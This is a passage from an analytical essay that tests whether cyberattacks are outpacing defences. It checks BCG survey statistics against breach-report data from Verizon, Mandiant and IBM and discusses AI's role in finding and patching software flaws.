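| Shadow AI | 18% | 30% | 12 points | 25 points |

The group with more controls did better on all three, but every difference is smaller than its margin of error. For the first pair, the formula for comparing two shares gives:

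1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 18 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 26) = 0.275, or 27.5 points

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 49.5 points in favour of companies with many controls to 5.5 points against them. The formula is only approximate for groups this small, but an exact test gives a similar result. If controls made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in five.

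The percentages also come from very few people. The figures of 24%, 29% and 18% match 4, 5 and 3 people out of 17, but no whole number out of 18, so one respondent probably gave no usable answer. If two more of those 17 had reported significant impact from AI vulnerability exploitation, the first figure would have been 35% and the gap would have halved. The agreement between the three rows adds little evidence, because the same few people supplied all the answers.

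BCG's meaning of "active" is also unclear. Elsewhere in the slideshow, the median number of implemented controls is one. If that applies to the 70 people who answered the question about controls, at least 35 of them had implemented one or none, yet BCG puts only 26 in the group with three or fewer active controls. "Active" therefore probably includes controls that a company was still piloting.

The label on the widest gap, "AI vulnerability exploitation", is also ambiguous. BCG's accompanying article describes it as attacks on flaws in a company's AI, but the survey's list of threats contains "AI-assisted vulnerability exploitation", which means using AI to exploit flaws in any kind of software. If the chart uses the answers to that question, the widest gap isn't about attacks on AI systems. Monitoring an AI agent would do little to stop an attacker who had used AI to find a flaw in the company's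 email server.

The controls may still work, since a sample this small could easily miss a real benefit. If the true shares were 24% and 46%, a survey would need about 70 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but only 70 of the 302 CISOs in BCG's survey answered the question about controls at all. A larger survey would also have to account for companies that added controls because of an earlier incident, since they would make the controls look less useful than they are.

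## Are attacks outpacing defences?

BCG's central claim compares two speeds, but its 2025 survey measured neither. Four measures would come closer:

- how soon attackers exploit a software flaw, compared with how soon companies repair it;
- how fast an intruder spreads through a network, compared with how fast the victim notices;
- the share of attacks that succeed;
- total losses.

Most of the available figures come from three annual reports, all published by companies that sell security products or services. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws only on the company's own investigations in 2025, so it mostly covers intrusions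 serious enough for the victim to hire specialists. IBM's study of data breaches runs to February 2026. None of the three uses a random sample of companies, and all their data predate Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Measure | Earlier figures | Newest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 | Mandiant |
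| Median time to repair a critical flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days | Verizon |
| Share of critical flaws fully repaired | 38% | 26% | Verizon |
| Median time an intruder goes unnoticed | 146 days in 2015, 11 in 2024 | 14 days in 2025 | Mandiant |
| Average time to identify and contain a breach | 241 days in the 2025 edition | 247 days | Baker Donelson, on IBM's study |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.88 million in 2024, $4.44 million in 2025 | $4.99 million | IBM |

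All six got worse in the latest year, although intruders still go unnoticed for far less time than they did a decade ago.

### Exploiting a flaw and repairing it

Since 2024, attackers have on average begun exploiting flaws before a patch exists, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Patching still helps, because a few zero-days can make the average negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after a patch is released. If attackers first use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is −7 days, yet companies had five days to patch nine of the ten. A median would better show how long companies usually have.

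For repairs, Verizon counts a flaw as critical if it appears in a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the catalogue. Besides repairing these flaws more slowly, the median organisation had 50% more of them to repair than a year before. The two changes multiply:

open flaws = new flaws per day × average days each one stays open

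With 1.5 times as many flaws to fix, each taking 1.34 times as long to fix, a typical organisation would have about twice as many open at any moment. This is approximate because Verizon gives medians, while this calculation requires means.

Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells software for finding and repairing flaws. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) describes Qualys's records in more detail and counts each flaw once for every machine that has it. The 45% and 80 million below follow from the other figures by arithmetic.

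| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws to repair, counted per machine | 69 million | 296 million | 527 million |
| Still open 28 days after CISA listed them | 45% | 27% | 35% |
| Number still open | 31 million | 80 million | 184 million |

Abbasi concludes that manual repair has reached its limit and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells. But between 2022 and 2024 the repair load more than quadrupled while the share still open after four weeks fell sharply, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. One bad year could be a setback or the start of a trend. Some of the growth in the load may come from Qualys scanning more machines, since the total rose 78% in 2025 while the median organisation's load rose only 50%.

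Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. The most likely explanation is that the nine-day figure is for one machine, while Verizon's covers every affected machine in an organisation. If so, companies fix most machines as quickly as before but take longer to reach the last ones, and a single unfixed machine may be enough for an attacker.

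### Spreading and detecting

An intruder usually has to move from the first compromised machine to more valuable ones. CrowdStrike calls the time this takes "breakout time", and put the average at 98 minutes for 2021 and 48 minutes for 2024. *IBM Data Reveals Economic Ceiling of Traditional Cybersecurity Approaches* gives CrowdStrike's latest figure as 29 minutes. THE Journal summarises research from August 2026 that also puts breakout times below 30 minutes.

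Mandiant's 22-second figure, which attracted more attention, is the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group gaining access. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. It fell mostly because the first group used to sell its access later on an underground market, but now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Help Net Security reports that such hand-offs occurred in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one of them, it reports, about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand, so a security team would have had that long to respond.

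Detection is much slower than the attacks. Organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, roughly 450 times CrowdStrike's 29 minutes. Those that learned from someone outside took a median of 25 days, up from 11 the year before. But 52% of Mandiant's clients found the first evidence themselves, compared with 43% in 2024.

The time an intruder goes unnoticed is an ambiguous measure of defence, because ransomware gangs announce themselves. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the gang. If a gang finishes its work in a day instead of a week, the intrusion is shorter, but the victim is no better defended. This probably explains part of the long fall from 146 days, a figure given in Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. Mandiant attributes the recent rise to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Koreans who got IT jobs under false identities,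 both of which went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

IBM's figure of 247 days is so much longer partly because it includes containment, and partly because it is an average, which a few very long breaches raise more than they would a median. Baker Donelson notes that the figure rose for the first time after five years of improvement, but the rise was only six days.

### What share of attacks succeed?

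Nobody has a good measure of whether attacks are outpacing defences, because nobody can count the attempts. A spam filter may block a thousand phishing emails from one campaign without an analyst ever looking at them.

Verizon's totals don't show how often attacks succeed, because they exclude failed attacks. Verizon counts something as an incident only if it has already compromised a system or its data. Confirmed breaches made up about 71% of the incidents it analysed for 2026. In the previous edition the share was 55%, or 12,195 breaches among 22,052 incidents, according to ASIS International (2025). The mix of contributors may also have changed between editions.

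Simulated attacks avoid the problem because the company running the test knows how many messages it sent. In Verizon's phishing simulations, the median success rate for voice calls and text messages was 40% higher than for email. This result can help companies decide what to train staff on, but it comes from 35 campaigns and doesn't show whether attackers are more successful than in earlier years.

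Ransomware gangs succeed when they get paid, and the evidence on payments favours defenders. Ransomware featured in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, but 69% of victims didn't pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Better backups may explain some of this, but the protection they give could weaken. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that gangs now attack backups and the systems that control logins, so that victims have to pay or rebuild.

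### Are losses growing?

IBM emphasises that the average cost of a breach rose 12% to a record, but the 2025 average was unusually low. *Data Breach Cost Benchmarks 2026* (2026) gives $4.88 million for 2024, so the increase over two years is 2.3%, less than inflation in most countries. Calculating total losses would also require the number of breaches, which IBM's average doesn't measure.

Official statistics come closer to a total. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024, while the number of complaints grew by less than a tenth over the four years. But most of the victims were individuals, and investment fraud was the largest category. In the British government's annual survey, the share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack shows no clear trend. It was 46% in 2020, 50% in 2024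 and 43% in 2025.

A single theft can also distort a year's total. In October 2026, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than a third of the losses Americans reported to the FBI for all of 2024.

### Signs of strain in late 2026

That theft was part of what people in the industry call "Black October". Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a reprint of a 30 November Reuters article, reports a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most had seen large increases in breaches in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli firm Sygnia, said the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

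| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%, but severe ones level |
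| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat |

These firms benefit when companies worry about attacks, but three of them played the surge down in the article, and turning customers away costs them money. So it's very likely that many firms were overloaded.

The size of the increase is harder to judge. Kobie (2026) opens *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* by writing that breaches have doubled, the top of the range Reuters gives. Requests for help can also rise faster than attacks, because a victim whom one firm turns away will call another, and both firms count the call. Rejections can rise faster still. A firm that can handle 100 cases a month turns away one victim if 101 call and 30 if 130 call, so a 29% increase in demand multiplies its rejections by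 30. Counts of the incidents that firms handled are more reliable, and they range from no change to a tripling.

In BCG's December 2026 survey of 1,000 leaders, 59% said successful attacks on their organisations had increased over 12 months, and 80% said attacks had become more sophisticated, according to EconoTimes. Unlike the 2025 survey, this one asked about change over time, which BCG needs to support its claim. It still relied on leaders' impressions, and sophistication is especially hard for victims to judge.

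A company's leader can truthfully report an increase in successful attacks even when the company's defences have improved. If a company faces 1,000 attempts and 1% succeed, it suffers ten successful attacks. If attempts then triple and better defences halve the success rate, it suffers 15.

"Successful" attacks may not have been harmful either. About 74% of the same leaders said they detected intrusions before harm occurred (0.16 × 89% + 0.84 × 71%). If everyone answered both questions, at least 33% reported both more successful attacks and early detection. Those leaders presumably counted break-ins as successful even if their teams then stopped them.

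### Can anyone separate AI from other causes?

AI explains little of the trends in the incident data up to 2025. The average time to exploit a flaw fell by 64 days between 2018 and 2024, or about 11 days a year, and language models were no use for writing exploits for most of that period. In 2025 it fell by only six days. FBI-recorded losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period.

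Verizon found that exploiting software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches compared with 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) rejects AI-assisted searches for flaws as an explanation because the data predate the boom in such searches. It attributes the change to slow patching, which Verizon says results from the growing number of flaws. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) also reports that Verizon's researchers consider slow patching a bigger cause than AI.

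In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's press office gives AI a larger role, writing that it is shrinking the time defenders have "from months to mere hours". The press office gives no measurement for this and acknowledges that Verizon's data are older than the latest models.

IBM does try to put a price on AI. It classes one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, 56% more than the year before, and gives their average cost as $6 million. Even if one accepts that classification, which victims can seldom verify, AI cannot explain the whole rise in costs. If AI-enabled breaches were a quarter of all breaches, the others must have averaged $4.65 million:

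(4.99 − 0.25 × 6) / 0.75 = 4.65

That is $0.21 million above the 2025 average for all breaches, so at least that much of the $0.55 million increase had another cause. If some breaches were accidents, the AI-enabled share was below a quarter and more of the increase had another cause. The calculation also assumes that AI made those breaches more expensive, but criminals who use AI may choose richer victims.

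AI is a more plausible cause in October 2026, because capable models and free software for running AI agents had spread during the year. Its role is fairly clear in some cases. On 21 October European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language many sites use. Kobie reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI. But the firms in the Reuters survey counted all incidents together, and a few widely exploited flaws or one very active gang could also produce a bad month. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek describes a year-long rise, which fits the gradual spread of a tool better than a sudden shock.

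### The case that attackers are pulling ahead

Several security vendors share BCG's view. Tenable, which sells tools for deciding which flaws to repair first, says in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that "attackers are winning the race between disclosure and remediation." In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), Limor Kessem argues more broadly that companies built their defences for attackers who work at human speed.

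The argument is that AI speeds up attackers' work more than companies' work, because much of the time a company takes to fix a flaw is spent on approvals and waiting. An attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine, while the company has to find every affected machine, test the patch, agree on a time to restart and check the result.

AI also increases the number of publicly known flaws. The Palo Alto Networks system NOVA confirmed more than 14,000 in two months. By the formula for open flaws, a company that has to deal with twice as many flaws must halve its repair time to keep the number of open flaws the same, but repair times have been rising. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI makes that comparison faster, so a company that patches slowly may be worse off after a flaw becomes public than it was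 before.

The main objection is that the number of catalogued flaws doesn't measure the number of break-ins. Many affected machines sit behind other protections, and Tenable points out that a new flaw on an isolated machine matters much less than an old one on an internet-facing machine. If companies repair the dangerous flaws first, the number of open flaws could double without doubling the damage. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level in a month when its total rose 41%, which is some evidence that this happens.

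### The case that basic security still works

Verizon summarises its view as "Refinement, not revolution". Daniel Lawson, a senior vice president at Verizon Business, says the foundational principles of security are the most effective defence. Phyllis Lee of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes lists of recommended controls, gives similar advice. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures.

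Verizon found that most AI-assisted malware used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing malware examples that did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with one known example or none. A defence that recognises the technique should therefore work whether a person or a model wrote the code. Similarly, a second login check stops most thieves who have only a password, however they got it.

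Companies could also reduce their risk considerably without buying any AI, by fixing basic security weaknesses. Baker Donelson reports that 53% of the breached organisations in IBM's study did not encrypt sensitive data. Among the suppliers in Verizon's data, only 23% had fully fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts, and resolving half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months.

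However, this evidence is now old, because Verizon and Mandiant were describing 2025 and models have since become able to find and exploit flaws that no list of known techniques includes. Patching is also the basic task that companies are managing worst. The Center for Internet Security's own *Security Stagflation* describes reports of flaws multiplying while the capacity to repair them stagnates. Advice to do the basics well doesn't help much if the amount of basic work grows by half every year.

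### The case that defenders gain in the long run

Carlini and colleagues, the Anthropic team that tested Claude Mythos Preview, expect AI to give defenders the advantage after a difficult transition. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, but software makers now run them routinely to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic sells the models that defenders would use, but the argument doesn't depend on whose models they are.

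Software makers have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, which attackers often lack, and can search it for flaws before anyone installs the program. They can also afford to search all of it, since this costs little compared with writing the software. Once a maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers can't exploit that flaw again.

Whether this is enough depends on how many flaws there are, a question that the security writer Bruce Schneier raised in 2014. If flaws are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable part of what attackers could find. If they are plentiful, attackers can always find another. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one before attackers do. The chance that attackers find at least one first is:

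1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If defenders find each flaw first 99% of the time, the chance that attackers find at least one first falls to 18%. Being somewhat better at searching therefore helps defenders little, and they have to find almost every flaw first.

The evidence on how many flaws remain is mixed. Mythos found only one minor flaw in the heavily audited curl, while NOVA's results average 3.6 confirmed flaws per project, about 1.4 of them of high or critical severity. That number is manageable for one project, but a company's software may contain hundreds of projects that each need maintaining. The Center for Internet Security reports that excess demand has already forced some flaw-reporting programmes, including curl's, to close.

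Even if companies fixed every software flaw, attackers could still get in by phishing or by persuading an employee to give them a password over the phone. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and another 16% with phishing.

### How fast do repairs reach the systems in use?

People who hold these views mostly agree that AI finds flaws quickly. They disagree about how long it will take to patch every affected machine after a flaw is found. Tenable and Abbasi expect patching to remain slow unless companies automate it. Verizon's advice assumes that careful companies can keep the delay short enough by choosing which flaws to fix first. Carlini and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when software makers remove most flaws before release and companies have fewer patches to install.

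The time it takes to install a security fix varies greatly between kinds of system. A web browser can download its own updates, so most people will have a fix within days without having to decide anything. A hospital may have to take a scanner out of service and wait for its manufacturer to approve the change. Mandiant found that espionage groups favour routers and similar network equipment, which often can't run ordinary security software. AI could make browsers much safer while making old network equipment more dangerous, so the balance between attack and defence may shift in different directions for different systems.

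By Abbasi's figures, an ordinary company that has a flaw from CISA's catalogue on 10,000 machines, and is repairing them at the 2025 rate, would still have 3,500 unrepaired after four weeks. About 900 of these are in what Abbasi calls the long tail and are not expected to be repaired. Finding the flaw before attackers did would not have protected those 900, and attackers would have learned from the published patch what to look for.

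Automatic repair would shrink both numbers, but it also carries risks. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did so much damage because it reached so many computers at once, and approvals exist partly to prevent such accidents. Companies can limit the danger by sending a patch to a few machines first and continuing only if those keep working. That might take an hour for a web server with several copies, but a factory line run by a single computer has no spare machine to test the patch on.
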